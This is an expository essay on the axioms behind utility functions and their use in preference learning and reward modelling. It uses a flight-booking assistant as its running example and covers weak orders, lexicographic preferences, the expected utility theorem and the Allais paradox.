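# Preference axioms and utility functions as the basis for learning what a user wants

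## What the axioms say and how a preference learner uses them

Preference learning uses a person's choices or answers to build a model of what they want. Recommender systems, shopping agents and chatbot training rely on it. Most such models assign each option a number, called its utility, and predict that the user prefers the option with the higher number. Utilities can represent a person's preferences only if those preferences meet certain conditions, called axioms, which economists and mathematicians worked out during the twentieth century. Real users violate both kinds of axiom that Fishburn (1970) distinguishes in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*: those that test consistency and those that merely simplify the problem.

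The example throughout is an assistant that learns which flights a user wants. Suppose it has found three flights to the same city on the same day.

| Flight | Price | Duration | Departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $300 | 5 hours | 10:00 |
| B | $400 | 3 hours | 10:00 |
| C | $200 | 8 hours | 06:00 |

Price, duration and departure time are attributes, the features on which the options differ. The options are whole tickets, and the user will take exactly one. The definitions below suit options like these, which exclude one another. A preference for flight A over flight B is clearer than a preference for having a dog over having a cat, which leaves open whether the person wants both or already owns one.

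### From single judgements to a ranking

The basic judgement is "the user likes A at least as much as B", written A ≽ B. A preference relation is the full record of these judgements over all the flights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* derives two further relations from it. The user strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, if A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. If both hold, the user is indifferent between A and B, written A ∼ B. Fishburn takes preference as a starting point rather than defining it in more basic terms, and supposes only that people can identify at least some of their preferences by questioning themselves. The assistant can do the same, since it needs to know which flight the user likes better but not why.

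Completeness means that for any two flights A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both. By the definitions of strict preference and indifference, exactly one of three things is then true: the user prefers A, prefers B, or is indifferent. This form of the axiom is called trichotomy. The assistant can therefore show the user any pair of flights and count on one of three answers. Completeness excludes a fourth answer, "I can't say", which expresses incomparability, meaning that the user neither prefers one flight nor judges the two equally good. A user might well feel this way about saving $100 if it meant losing two hours.

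How much completeness an assistant needs depends on its job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person who has to choose one of five things and knows which she likes best doesn't need to rank the other four. Likewise, an assistant that books a single flight only needs to know which one the user likes best, but an assistant that has to predict what the user will want next month, when the favourite has sold out, also needs to know how the user ranks the other options.

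Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If the user likes the $300 flight at least as much as the $400 flight, and the $400 flight at least as much as the dawn flight, the assistant can infer without asking that the user likes the $300 flight at least as much as the dawn flight. A hundred flights form 4,950 pairs, but a standard sorting procedure that relies on transitivity can rank the flights with fewer than 600 questions.

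A preference relation that is complete and transitive is called a weak order. It is "weak" because two flights can tie in the ranking.

In a weak order, indifference is also transitive. If A ∼ B and B ∼ C, then A ≽ B and B ≽ C, so A ≽ C. Likewise, C ≽ B and B ≽ A, so C ≽ A, and therefore A ∼ C. This proof doesn't use completeness, but the assistant relies on completeness in practice to infer indifference, because it usually observes only that the user leans neither way. Fishburn glosses indifference as "no preference", but without completeness, a user with no preference between two options may simply be unable to compare them. For example, a user who cannot weigh A against C may be just as unable to weigh A against a copy of C that costs $10 less, yet plainly prefer the cheaper copy to C. If the assistant recorded both cases as ties, it would wrongly conclude that C and its cheaper copy are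 equally good.

In a weak order, indifference must be transitive as well as strict preference. Take a user who ignores any price difference below $10 and compares three otherwise identical tickets at $300, $306 and $312. The user is indifferent between the first two and between the last two, but prefers the $300 ticket to the $312 one. Every pair gets one of the three permitted answers and strict preference is transitive, but indifference is not, so these preferences are not a weak order.

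A utility function gives each flight a real number u such that u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. The relation ≥ on real numbers is complete (of any two numbers, one is at least as large as the other) and transitive (if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z). So a user's preferences can have a utility function only if they are also complete and transitive, that is, only if they are a weak order. Conversely, every weak order over a finite list of flights has a utility function, though this requires a proof. Fishburn calls results of this type the fundamental theorem of utility.

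### What von Neumann and Morgenstern assumed

A standby ticket might put the user on flight A with probability 0.7 and on flight C with probability 0.3. Decision theorists use the word "lottery" for any option that, like this ticket, yields each of several outcomes with a stated probability. The best-known axioms for preferences over lotteries come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Utility was a side issue for them. In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), they describe their standpoint on it as "mainly opportunistic", and they added the proof of their utility theorem only as an appendix to the second edition.

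Their axioms fall into three groups. The first concerns ordering. For any two objects u and v, "one and only one" of the relations u = v, u > v and u < v holds, and if u > v and v > w, then u > w. The book therefore states completeness as trichotomy and transitivity in terms of strict preference.

The second group of axioms connects the ordering with chance. Write αu + (1 − α)v for a lottery that yields u with probability α and v otherwise, with α strictly between 0 and 1. If v is better than u, every such mixture is better than u, and if v is worse, every mixture is worse than u. Continuity requires that if w lies strictly between u and v, some mixture of u and v is worse than w and another is better. For a user who ranks A above B and B above C, a standby ticket that yields either A or C beats a confirmed seat on B if the chance of A is high enough, and loses to it if the chance is low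 enough.

The third group of axioms covers how lotteries are described. The order in which the parts of a mixture are listed does not matter, and a two-stage lottery is equivalent to the single-stage lottery with the same overall probabilities.

Modern textbooks give a different list of axioms: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Independence means that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery does not change which one the user prefers. For example, one standby ticket gives the user a 70 percent chance of flight A and a 30 percent chance of flight C, and another gives a 70 percent chance of flight B and the same 30 percent chance of C. A user who prefers A to B must prefer the first ticket under independence, because the chance of C is the same on both.

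The book contains no such axiom, even in the third edition of 1953, and this confused its readers for some years. Fishburn and Wakker (1995) reconstruct what happened in *The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences*. The objects u and v in the axioms are indifference classes rather than individual lotteries, each class containing all the lotteries that the person finds equally good. This is why the book uses an equals sign where a modern author would write ∼. It is also why the book needs no separate axiom that indifference is transitive, since nobody can sort lotteries into such classes unless it is.

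Independence comes in the same way. To mix two classes of equally good lotteries, one takes a lottery from each and mixes those. The result is well defined only if it does not matter which lotteries one takes. So if A and A′ are equally good, A mixed with C has to be as good as A′ mixed with C, which is already a version of independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared mixing to adding masses, where swapping one body for another of equal mass leaves the total unchanged. Fishburn and Wakker accept the mathematics but reject the comparison, because experience has confirmed that the condition holds for masses, while studies of choice under risk have often found that people violate it for lotteries.

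Norman Dalkey, at the RAND Corporation, noticed most of this in an internal memo of 1949. Jacob Marschak and John Nash published the first explicit statements of independence in 1950, in the same issue of *Econometrica*, and in 1952 Edmond Malinvaud explained in print where *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* had assumed it implicitly. Later writers often credited the axiom to Paul Samuelson, who had heard of it from Marschak. Marschak also thought it unfortunate to start from indifference classes, because people compare lotteries, not classes of them. The same objection applies to a preference learner, because the assistant sees the user choose one lottery ticket over another but never sees an indifference class. It therefore has to assume independence explicitly. If the user's preferences satisfy independence and the other three axioms, there is a utility function whose probability-weighted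 average ranks the lotteries as the user does. This result is the expected utility theorem.

### Where additivity came from

Many preference learners also assume that the utility of a flight is the sum of one term for price, one for duration and one for departure time. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not imply this additivity, because they treat each flight as a single object and not as a set of attributes.

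The two ideas are easy to confuse because both are called independence. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's version concerns the alternatives in a lottery, of which the user will get only one. They stressed that these are "mutually exclusive, so that no possibility of complementarity and the like exists". But a flight's attributes, such as its price, duration and departure time, come together, so the value of one can depend on the others. A user might pay $50 to cut two hours from a daytime flight but not from an overnight flight, because they sleep through those hours anyway. This user can satisfy every axiom about lotteries, but no sum of separate terms for each attribute reproduces both choices, since the same change in price and duration would have to raise the sum for the daytime flight and lower it for the overnight one.

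Economists used the additive formula before anyone had justified it. According to Fishburn and Wakker, economists in the late nineteenth century usually valued a bundle of goods by adding up the values of its components, although Irving Fisher recognised in 1892 that this could be impossible when goods complement or replace each other. In the 1940s, Sono, Leontief and Samuelson gave conditions under which adding the values is legitimate. Sono published in Japanese during the war, and few economists elsewhere knew the work until it was translated in 1961.

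The versions that later authors build on are from the 1960s. Debreu's *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) used one geometrical result, about three families of parallel lines in a plane, to treat three problems of utility measurement, including choice among actions made up of independent factors. In 1964 the psychologist Duncan Luce and the statistician John Tukey set out axioms for comparing pairs formed from two kinds of quantity, according to the abstract that *Fundamental Measurement* quotes. Fishburn added a series of papers between 1965 and 1969 and two chapters of the 1970 book, one for finite and one for infinite sets of options. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in their 1976 book on decisions with multiple objectives, called the central condition preferential independence, meaning that preferences over some attributes do not depend on the levels of the others. For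 the flight user, the choice between "$300 and 5 hours" and "$400 and 3 hours" must be the same whether both planes leave at 10:00 or both at 06:00.

### Two kinds of learner

One kind of learner asks the user about attributes and computes utility as a weighted sum. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes the usual form, in which each attribute has a weight and a scale that runs from 0 at its worst level to 1 at its best, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose the user's answers give price and duration a weight of 0.4 each and departure time 0.2, and place $300 at 0.5 on the price scale and 5 hours at 0.6 on the duration scale. Flight A then scores 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.64. Flight B scores 0.60 and flight C 0.40, so the assistant books A. It can also score a flight that the user has never seen. For example, one that costs $200, takes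 3 hours and leaves at 06:00 gets 0.80. This method assumes that cutting the duration from 5 hours to 3 adds the same utility whatever the ticket costs and whenever the plane leaves. That is a strong assumption, and the textbook warns that it often fails.

The other kind of learner fits a score to many pairwise choices. It shows the user two flights at a time and records which one they pick. Starting from arbitrary scores, it raises those of chosen flights and lowers those of rejected ones until the scores match the recorded choices as closely as they can. Because people sometimes contradict themselves, most such learners treat each choice as partly random. In the Bradley–Terry model, for example, the probability of picking A over B depends on the difference between their scores. Instead of a sum, the score can be the output of a neural network that takes in the whole description of a flight,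 which could learn the difference between day and night flights if enough of the recorded choices reflect it. AI developers train reward models this way, using people's choices between two chatbot replies. The question is usually a forced choice, with no option for "equal" or "cannot say", so people have to pick one from every pair they are shown, before any fitting begins.

Both learners assign one number to each option, and ranking options by number always produces a weak order. If a user picks A over B, B over C and C over A, the learner still gives each option a score, and the scores contradict at least one of those choices. The table lists each axiom with what the learner can do when it holds.

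| Axiom | What it lets the learner do |
|---|---|
| Completeness (trichotomy) | Ask about any two flights, read every answer as "first", "second" or "equal", and give every flight a place in the ranking |
| Transitivity | Infer the user's choice between A and C from the choices between A and B and between B and C; give equally good flights the same number |
| Continuity | Locate B between A and C by varying the odds of a standby ticket that leads to A or C |
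| Independence | Together with the three axioms above, score an uncertain ticket by averaging the utilities of its outcomes |
| Preferential independence | Compare prices and durations at one departure time and carry the result over to all others, a precondition for scoring a flight as a sum |

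## Turning a ranking into numbers

An assistant that has ranked a hundred flights could store the ranking as a list of 4,950 pairs. *Multiattribute Utility Theory* (Abdellaoui and Gonzales, 2013) gives the practical reason for using numbers instead, which is that a full list of pairs can be too long to store and too slow to search for the best option. One number per flight can represent the same preferences if suitable numbers exist. For a finite menu, they exist whenever the user's preferences are a weak order. Each flight's number can then be the count of flights on the menu that it is at least as good as, including itself.

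Suppose the assistant has found two more flights, D and E, and the user's ranking is D ≻ A ∼ E ≻ B ≻ C.

| Flight | At least as good as | Count | Round of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | D, A, E, B, C | 5 | 4 |
| A | A, E, B, C | 4 | 3 |
| E | A, E, B, C | 4 | 3 |
| B | B, C | 2 | 2 |
| C | C | 1 | 1 |

The counts put the flights in the user's order and give the tied pair the same number. This works for any weak order. For any two flights X and Y, if X ≽ Y, then by transitivity X is at least as good as everything that Y is at least as good as, so X's count is no smaller than Y's. If X ≽ Y does not hold, then Y ≽ X by completeness, so Y's count includes everything in X's count. It also includes Y itself, which X's does not, so Y's count is larger. Therefore u(X) ≥ u(Y) exactly when X ≽ Y.

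The last column comes from a different proof, which Osborne and Rubinstein give in *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (2023). They assign 1 to the worst option on the menu and anything tied with it, then remove those options. The worst of what remains gets a 2, and so on until the menu is empty.

### Why a fitted score is always consistent

Going from numbers to a ranking is easier and requires no assumptions about the user. Any numbers, even ones assigned by throwing dice, rank the flights in a weak order, because ≥ on the real numbers is complete and transitive. A model that outputs one number per option therefore always gives a consistent ranking, which is not evidence that the user is consistent.

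Many users' preferences are not transitive. Osborne and Rubinstein asked people to compare nine holiday packages two at a time, and only 15 percent of about 1,300 respondents gave fully transitive answers. Scores fitted to any other respondent's answers would still rank the nine packages consistently, even though the answers themselves were inconsistent.

Contradictions in the preferences show up as a poor fit between the scores and the data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three chatbot replies. Across a pool of annotators, the first reply beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. In the Bradley–Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds of choosing one reply over the other, which here is log 2 for each pair.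 The three differences must add up to zero, because each score is added once and subtracted once, but to match the data they would have to add up to 3 log 2. The best fit gives all three replies the same score and predicts an even split on every pair. A three-way tie is a valid weak order, so the cycle can't be found from the ranking alone, only by comparing the predicted 1/2 with the observed 2/3.

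*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that an exact Bradley–Terry score exists if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. It adds that practitioners fit the model whether or not the data meet this condition. The same caution applies when the "user" is a language model. Researchers have commonly treated cycles in such models' choices as noise around one underlying ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested that assumption and rejected it for every combination of model and data set it examined.

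It still makes sense to start with a single score, because the learner needs fewer answers if one does describe the preferences. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) illustrates this with a toy example of K replies to one prompt. Each reply takes part in K − 1 comparisons, and all of them help to estimate its score, whereas a learner that makes no assumption about order has to estimate each pair from that pair's annotations alone. Models that can represent circular preferences, such as the one in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026), may therefore need more data to reach the same accuracy.

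### Infinitely many options

A menu of flights is finite, but a utility formula usually applies to any price and duration, so it covers infinitely many possible flights. A flight's utility then can't be defined as the number of flights it is at least as good as, since that number may be infinite.

Numbers that match the ranking still exist if the options are countable, meaning that they can be listed in a sequence. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* assigns the numbers one option at a time. If the next option on the list ties with an earlier one, it takes the same number. Otherwise, it takes a number above, below or between the earlier numbers, according to its place in the ranking. There is always room because there is another real number between any two different ones. For example, a sixth flight that the user ranks between D and A could get 4.5.

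The set of real numbers between 200 and 800 is uncountable, and for uncountable sets of options, completeness and transitivity no longer guarantee that a utility function exists. Osborne and Rubinstein trace the first analysis of this problem to Herman Wold in 1943. The point was slow to spread. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticised finance textbooks, including Fama and Miller's, for asserting that the two axioms suffice.

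A weak order has a utility function if and only if it has a countable order-dense subset. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, credits this condition to Garrett Birkhoff in 1948 and Gerard Debreu in 1954. Order-dense means that whenever the user prefers X to Y, the subset contains some Z such that X ≽ Z ≽ Y.

Milestones make a form of counting work again. The first milestone in a list is worth 1/2 point, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, so even infinitely many are worth no more than 1 point in total. An option gets a milestone's points once if it ties with the milestone and twice if it is strictly better. If X ≽ Y, then X gets all the points that Y gets. If X ≻ Y, then X gets more, because a milestone Z lies between them. If X is strictly better than Z, X gets Z's points twice and Y gets them at most once. If X ties with Z, then Z is strictly better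 than Y, so X gets Z's points once and Y gets none of them.

The condition is also necessary. Suppose a utility function exists. For every pair of fractions, pick an option whose utility lies between them, if there is one. These options separate any X and Y that have a third option strictly between them. The remaining pairs are gaps, where the user prefers X to Y and no option lies strictly between them. Each gap in utility contains a fraction and no two gaps overlap, so there are only countably many gaps. Adding an option at each end of every gap completes the set of milestones.

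Nobody can check this condition by asking a user questions, but a more intuitive one implies it. Suppose the flights cover every combination of price and duration within some range, and every strict preference survives sufficiently small changes to both flights. Then the flights whose price and duration are both rational numbers can serve as milestones. This robustness to small changes is also called continuity, but von Neumann and Morgenstern's axiom of that name concerns changes in probability, not in the flights.

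### Safety first, then price

Some users refuse to trade one attribute for another. For example, a user might always take the flight with the better safety rating and compare prices only when the ratings tie. This preference is called lexicographic because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then by the second to break ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* describes one good as having absolute priority, so that no amount of the other can make up for losing some of it. Such a preference is complete and transitive, but no utility function represents it if the safety rating can be any real number from 0 to 1.

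Debreu proved this result in 1954. Dean's version of the proof needs only two levels of the second attribute, say prices of $200 and $300. Suppose there were a utility function u. At any safety level s, the user prefers the cheaper ticket, so u(s, $200) > u(s, $300), and these two numbers mark off an interval on the real line. Now take a higher safety level t. The user prefers even the expensive ticket at t to the cheap one at s, so u(t, $300) > u(s, $200), and the whole interval for t lies above the interval for s. The intervals for different safety levels therefore never overlap. Each interval contains a fraction, so one could assign a different fraction to every safety level. But Georg Cantor proved that one can list all the fractions in a sequence but not all the real numbers from 0 to 1, so there are not enough fractions for every safety level, and u cannot exist.

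The lexicographic user also fails the continuity test. If two tickets are equally safe, this user prefers the $200 one to the $300 one, but reverses that preference if the $300 ticket is even slightly safer.

Someone who is willing to make trade-offs may still have preferences that no utility function can represent. Banerjee (2018), in *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences*, describes a car buyer who first judges each car on its mix of safety and mileage, and chooses by mileage alone when two cars come out equal. This buyer gives up some safety for mileage, but still has no utility function if the mix can take a continuum of values and, at each value, there are cars that differ in mileage.

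The difficulty disappears when there are finitely many options, because a large enough weight on the first attribute has the same effect as giving it absolute priority. Osborne and Rubinstein's example is a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. The customer wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The formula 50 × row − column + 1 ranks all 2,000 seats correctly, since moving back one row gains 50 points and the best and worst seats in a row are only 49 points apart.

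For the flight user, suppose safety ratings are whole stars and prices on the menu run from $200 to $800. An extra star has to outweigh the largest possible saving, $600. If utility is a weight times the number of stars, minus the price in dollars, any weight above 600 gives the right order. The table compares a weight that is too small with one that is large enough.

| Flight | Stars | Price | Utility at weight 500 | Utility at weight 700 |
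|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | $800 | 1,700 | 2,700 |
| Q | 4 | $200 | 1,800 | 2,600 |
| R | 4 | $450 | 1,550 | 2,350 |
| S | 3 | $210 | 1,290 | 1,890 |

At a weight of 500, Q overtakes the safer P. At 700 the order is the user's own.

Then a new five-star flight appears at $950. At a weight of 700 it scores 2,550, which is less than Q's 2,600, so with P sold out the assistant would book Q, the four-star flight, against the user's wishes. A weight above 750 fixes this case, but if the ratings start to include half stars, a 4.5-star flight at $700 outscores Q only if the weight is above 1,000. In general the weight has to exceed the difference in price divided by the difference in stars, and when ratings can be arbitrarily close together, no weight is large enough for every pair of flights.

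The weight is also easy to misread. This user would not give up a star for any saving, but a weight of 700 looks like a willingness to pay up to $700 for another star. More questions about P, Q, R and S would not rule out this reading, because every weight above 600 fits the answers equally well.

Airlines price tickets in cents and ratings have a limited number of decimals, so no real menu is a continuum, and some utility function always fits the flights on offer. But when a weighted sum is extended to flights outside the data, it can predict trade-offs that the user would never make. An assistant that knows its user is lexicographic can avoid this by storing two numbers per flight and comparing safety first. (If the user also treats nearly equal ratings as ties, the rule is a lexicographic semiorder, which need not be transitive.) John Chipman showed in 1960 that an ordered list of utility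 functions can represent any weak order, though Varma points out that even a countably infinite list is sometimes too short. An unordered set of utilities is used to represent incomplete preferences instead. Mandler concludes that having a single utility function is a poor test of how simple a preference is. The flight user's preference is an example, since it takes only two numbers per flight to describe, even though no single utility function can represent it on a continuum.

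### Order and nothing else

The five flights at the start of this section had two columns of numbers, 5, 4, 4, 2, 1 and 4, 3, 3, 2, 1. Both represent the same ranking, as do infinitely many others. A function f is increasing if f(x) > f(y) whenever x > y. If u represents a user's preferences and f is increasing, then f(u) represents them too, because applying f to two numbers never changes which is larger. For example, doubling the utilities, adding 7 to them or cubing them preserves the ranking. Conversely, any two utility functions for the same preferences put the options in the same order, so some increasing function turns one into the other.

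These utilities are ordinal, which means they represent only the order of the options. In the column of counts, A and B differ by 2 while D and A differ by 1, but this does not mean the user cares more about getting A instead of B than about getting D instead of A. In the other column, both differences are 1.

To pick the best flight from a list, an assistant needs to know only how the user ranks the flights. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) makes the same point about reward models. An increasing transformation of the true reward may change the predicted probability that a person chooses one reply over another, but the same reply still ranks highest.

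Adding, subtracting or averaging the numbers causes problems. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-$N$* (2026) deals with a system that generates several replies to a prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward, and has to weigh better replies against longer waits. Raw rewards from a model trained on comparisons have no common scale across prompts, so it is unclear what subtracting a penalty for waiting from them would mean. The method therefore replaces each reward with the probability that a fresh reply to the same prompt would score lower, which is the counting rule expressed as a share. This puts every prompt on a scale from 0 to 1, but the designers still have to assume that a given rise in the share is worth the same wait on every prompt, because the ranking does not imply it.

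Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only the winner of each comparison can always select the model the developer prefers. In their example, one language model corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, and another improves the style of its answers on two others. The second model wins two comparisons out of three, although the first model's improvement is far more valuable. Bradley–Terry scores do not solve the problem, because their differences reflect how reliably people choose one reply over the other. Nearly everyone prefers a reply without a spelling mistake, and nearly everyone prefers a reply without dangerous advice, so the two improvements would look equally large.

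Whitfill and Slocum instead asked people how much they would pay for the better reply, and collected more than 25,000 such judgements. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 percent less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The comparison favours the first model, because it was trained on the same kind of data it had to predict, but the result still suggests that people's answers about strength of preference are not just noise.

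The flight assistant meets the same limit as soon as chance is involved. Suppose it has to choose between a confirmed seat on A and a standby ticket that leads to D or B with equal probability. It compares the utility of A with the average utility of the standby ticket. With the counts, A has 4 and the standby ticket averages 3.5, so the assistant books A. With the rounds of removal, the two tie at 3. With the cubes of the counts, A has 64 and the standby ticket averages 66.5, so the assistant takes the standby ticket. Yet all three sets of numbers represent the user's ranking of the five flights. To choose between the tickets, the assistant needs an interval-scale utility, one whose differences can be compared, and it cannot get that from a ranking of confirmed flights.

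## Measuring strength of preference with lotteries

The assistant could not use a ranking of confirmed flights to choose between booking flight A and taking a standby ticket. Ordinary tickets raise the same problem, because any flight can be late. Suppose the user is going to a wedding at 17:00. Flight A should land at 15:00 and the more expensive flight B at 13:00, but A is three hours late on 20 percent of days and B on 10 percent. The table lists the four possible outcomes from best to worst, with utilities that can't be worked out from the ranking alone.

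| Outcome | Landing | Price | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on time | 15:00 | $300 | 1 |
| B on time | 13:00 | $400 | 0.9 |
| B late | 16:00 | $400 | 0.6 |
| A late | 18:00 | $300 | 0 |

If both flights were certain to be on time, the user would take A. But ticket A has a 20 percent chance of the worst outcome, while ticket B always leads to one of the two middle outcomes. The right choice depends on how much the user minds missing the wedding compared with paying another $100.

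### The standard gamble

The assistant gives the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. For each outcome in between, it offers the user a choice between that outcome for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. It varies p until the user is indifferent between the two, and that value of p is the outcome's utility. Researchers who measure health preferences call this method the standard gamble.

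To measure the user's preference for "B on time", the assistant might first offer a choice between B on time and a gamble with a 50 percent chance of A on time and A late otherwise. The user chooses B. The user still prefers B when the chance is 75 percent, but takes the gamble at 95 percent. If each question halves the remaining range, seven answers are enough to find the probability at which the user is indifferent to within one percentage point. Suppose that probability is 0.9 for B on time and 0.6 for B late.

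Ticket B then has an average utility of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87, and ticket A has 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.80, so the assistant books B, although the user prefers A when both are punctual. A second user might rank the four outcomes identically but be indifferent at 0.7 and 0.3. For that user, ticket B averages 0.66 and ticket A still averages 0.80, so the assistant should book A.

A utility of 0.9 means the user would accept up to a 10 percent risk of missing the wedding to swap B on time for A on time. Someone who dislikes gambling would accept less risk and so get a higher number, even with the same feelings about weddings and money. The method therefore measures strength of preference only by how much risk the user will take. Von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged this and described utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

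### Why averaging works

The expected utility theorem says that if a user's preferences over lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence, then the user ranks all lotteries by their average utility, using utilities found this way. *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory*, on the History of Economic Thought website, gives a full proof. The two tickets are enough to show where the proof uses each axiom.

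Independence ensures that when a gamble can end only in the best or the worst outcome, the user prefers a higher chance of the best. For example, suppose the best outcome is that A is on time and the worst is that A is late. One gamble gives a 90 percent chance that A is on time, and another gives a 50 percent chance. Both include a 50 percent chance of the best outcome and a 10 percent chance of the worst. The remaining 40 percent brings the best outcome in the first gamble and the worst in the second. By independence, the shared part does not affect the preference, so the user prefers the first gamble.

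As p rises from 0 to 1, the user therefore switches from B on time to the gamble only once. Continuity ensures that the user is indifferent at the switching point. If the user strictly preferred B there, B would also beat a gamble with a slightly higher p, so the switch would come later, and a strict preference for the gamble would likewise mean the switch came earlier. By completeness, the only remaining possibility is indifference. A user who won't accept any risk of missing the wedding violates continuity. This user takes B at every p below 1, so the assistant would give B on time a utility of 1 and wrongly record a tie with A on time.

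Ticket B yields B on time with probability 0.9 and B late with probability 0.1. The user is indifferent between B on time and a gamble with a 0.9 chance of the best outcome, and between B late and a gamble with a 0.6 chance of it. By independence, the assistant can replace each outcome with its gamble and leave the ticket equally good. The ticket is then a two-stage gamble that ends in either the best or the worst outcome, and the overall chance of the best is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.87. By transitivity, the user is indifferent between ticket B and a single gamble with that chance. Ticket A is already a gamble on the same two outcomes, with a 0.80 chance of the best, so the user prefers ticket B. A ticket's average utility is thus the chance of the best outcome in an equally good gamble.

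The choice of 0 and 1 for the worst and best outcomes was arbitrary, but it fixes the utility of every other outcome. Suppose U and V are two utility functions whose averages both rank the user's lotteries correctly. Since the user is indifferent between B on time and the 0.9 gamble, both functions must place B on time nine tenths of the way up from the worst outcome to the best. Every other outcome's position is fixed in the same way, so V = bU + c for some positive b and some c. Utility is therefore unique up to its scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Doubling the utilities or adding 7 to them preserves the ranking of lotteries, but cubing them does not, although it preserves the ranking of outcomes. Ratios of differences in utility are also the same on every permitted scale. For this user, going from B on time to B late lowers utility three times as much as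 going from A on time to B on time. But each user has a separate scale, so the assistant cannot add up the utilities of two travellers without some further assumption.

New outcomes can be added without measuring the old ones again, even if they lie outside the original range. Suppose a better flight D appears, and the user is indifferent between A on time for certain and an 80 percent chance of D on time with a 20 percent chance of A late. Since A on time has utility 1 and A late has utility 0, 1 = 0.8 × u(D), so D on time has utility 1.25. Outcomes worse than A late get negative utilities in the same way.

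The exact wording of the continuity axiom matters. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, checked a proof of the theorem in the proof language Lean. The usual axiom applies only when one lottery ranks strictly between two others. Li's also applies when the middle lottery ties with the best one, and then requires some mixture of the best and the worst to be strictly better than the middle one. Independence rules that out, so only users who find all lotteries equally good satisfy Li's axioms as written. The proof is valid, but it doesn't apply to a user who prefers one flight to another.

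### Choices that no utility function fits

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais proposed two choices between very large sums, here in millions of francs.

| | Safer option | Riskier option |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 100 for certain | 500 with probability 0.10, 100 with probability 0.89, nothing with probability 0.01 |
| Second choice | 100 with probability 0.11, otherwise nothing | 500 with probability 0.10, otherwise nothing |

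Many people choose the safer option first and the riskier one second. Set the utility of nothing at 0, which the free zero point allows. The first choice then means that

u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100), so 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500).

The second choice implies that 0.10 u(500) > 0.11 u(100), the opposite of what the first implies. Risk aversion cannot explain this pair of choices, because the contradiction holds for any values of u(100) and u(500). The choices violate independence, which says that changing a part shared by both options cannot change which option is better. In the first choice, both options include a 0.89 chance of 100 million, and the second choice replaces this with a 0.89 chance of nothing.

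Allais's other example, the common-ratio effect, is simpler. In a version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, people chose between $3,000 for certain and an 80 percent chance of $4,000, and then between a 25 percent chance of $3,000 and a 20 percent chance of $4,000. The chances of winning in the second choice are a quarter of those in the first. If u(3,000) > 0.8 u(4,000), then 0.25 u(3,000) > 0.2 u(4,000), so anyone who takes the sure $3,000 should also take the 25 percent chance of $3,000. But 80 percent of people took the sure amount in the first choice, and 65 percent took the riskier option in the second.

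These famous results depend heavily on the design of the experiment. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) reanalysed 81 experiments in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* and called the paradox "a fragile empirical finding". They also reanalysed experiments on the common-ratio effect in *How common is the common-ratio effect* (2022), using 14,909 pairs of choices. They asked whether people who switch in Allais's direction outnumber those who switch the other way.

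| Result | Allais choices | Common-ratio choices |
|---|---|---|
| Usual effect | 38 designs (46.9%) | 85 designs (59.4%) |
| No effect | 27 designs (33.3%) | 43 designs (30.1%) |
| Reverse effect | 16 designs (19.8%) | 15 designs (10.5%) |

The share of people who violate independence varies just as much. In Kahneman and Tversky's version of the Allais choices, 59 percent of 75 people switched in the usual direction and nobody switched the other way. Blavatskyy and colleagues report that in Huck and Müller's laboratory experiment with small payoffs, only 4 of 79 people violated independence with hypothetical money and 6 of 74 with real money.

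The common-ratio pattern is more likely when the prizes are large and hypothetical, when the middle prize is close to the top one, and when the probabilities are divided by a larger number. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that showing the options as plain probabilities, rather than in two stages, raises the chance of the pattern by 21 percentage points. A two-stage description makes the shared part visible ("75 percent of the time you get nothing either way"), which may be why people then ignore it. An assistant that asks about ordinary delays can expect fewer violations than Allais's questions about millions produced, but still some.

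### Preference or noise

A person who switches may have chosen carelessly one of the two times, and careless switches can be more common in one direction than the other. Take a user who satisfies independence exactly and chooses with Bradley–Terry noise. If the sure option is ahead by 2 units of utility, this user picks it 88 percent of the time. Dividing the chance of winning in both options by four cuts the lead to 0.5, and the user then picks the safer option only 62 percent of the time. If the errors are independent, the user shows the common-ratio pattern 33 percent of the time and the reverse 7 percent of the time. An experimenter who compared those two figures would wrongly conclude that the user violates independence.

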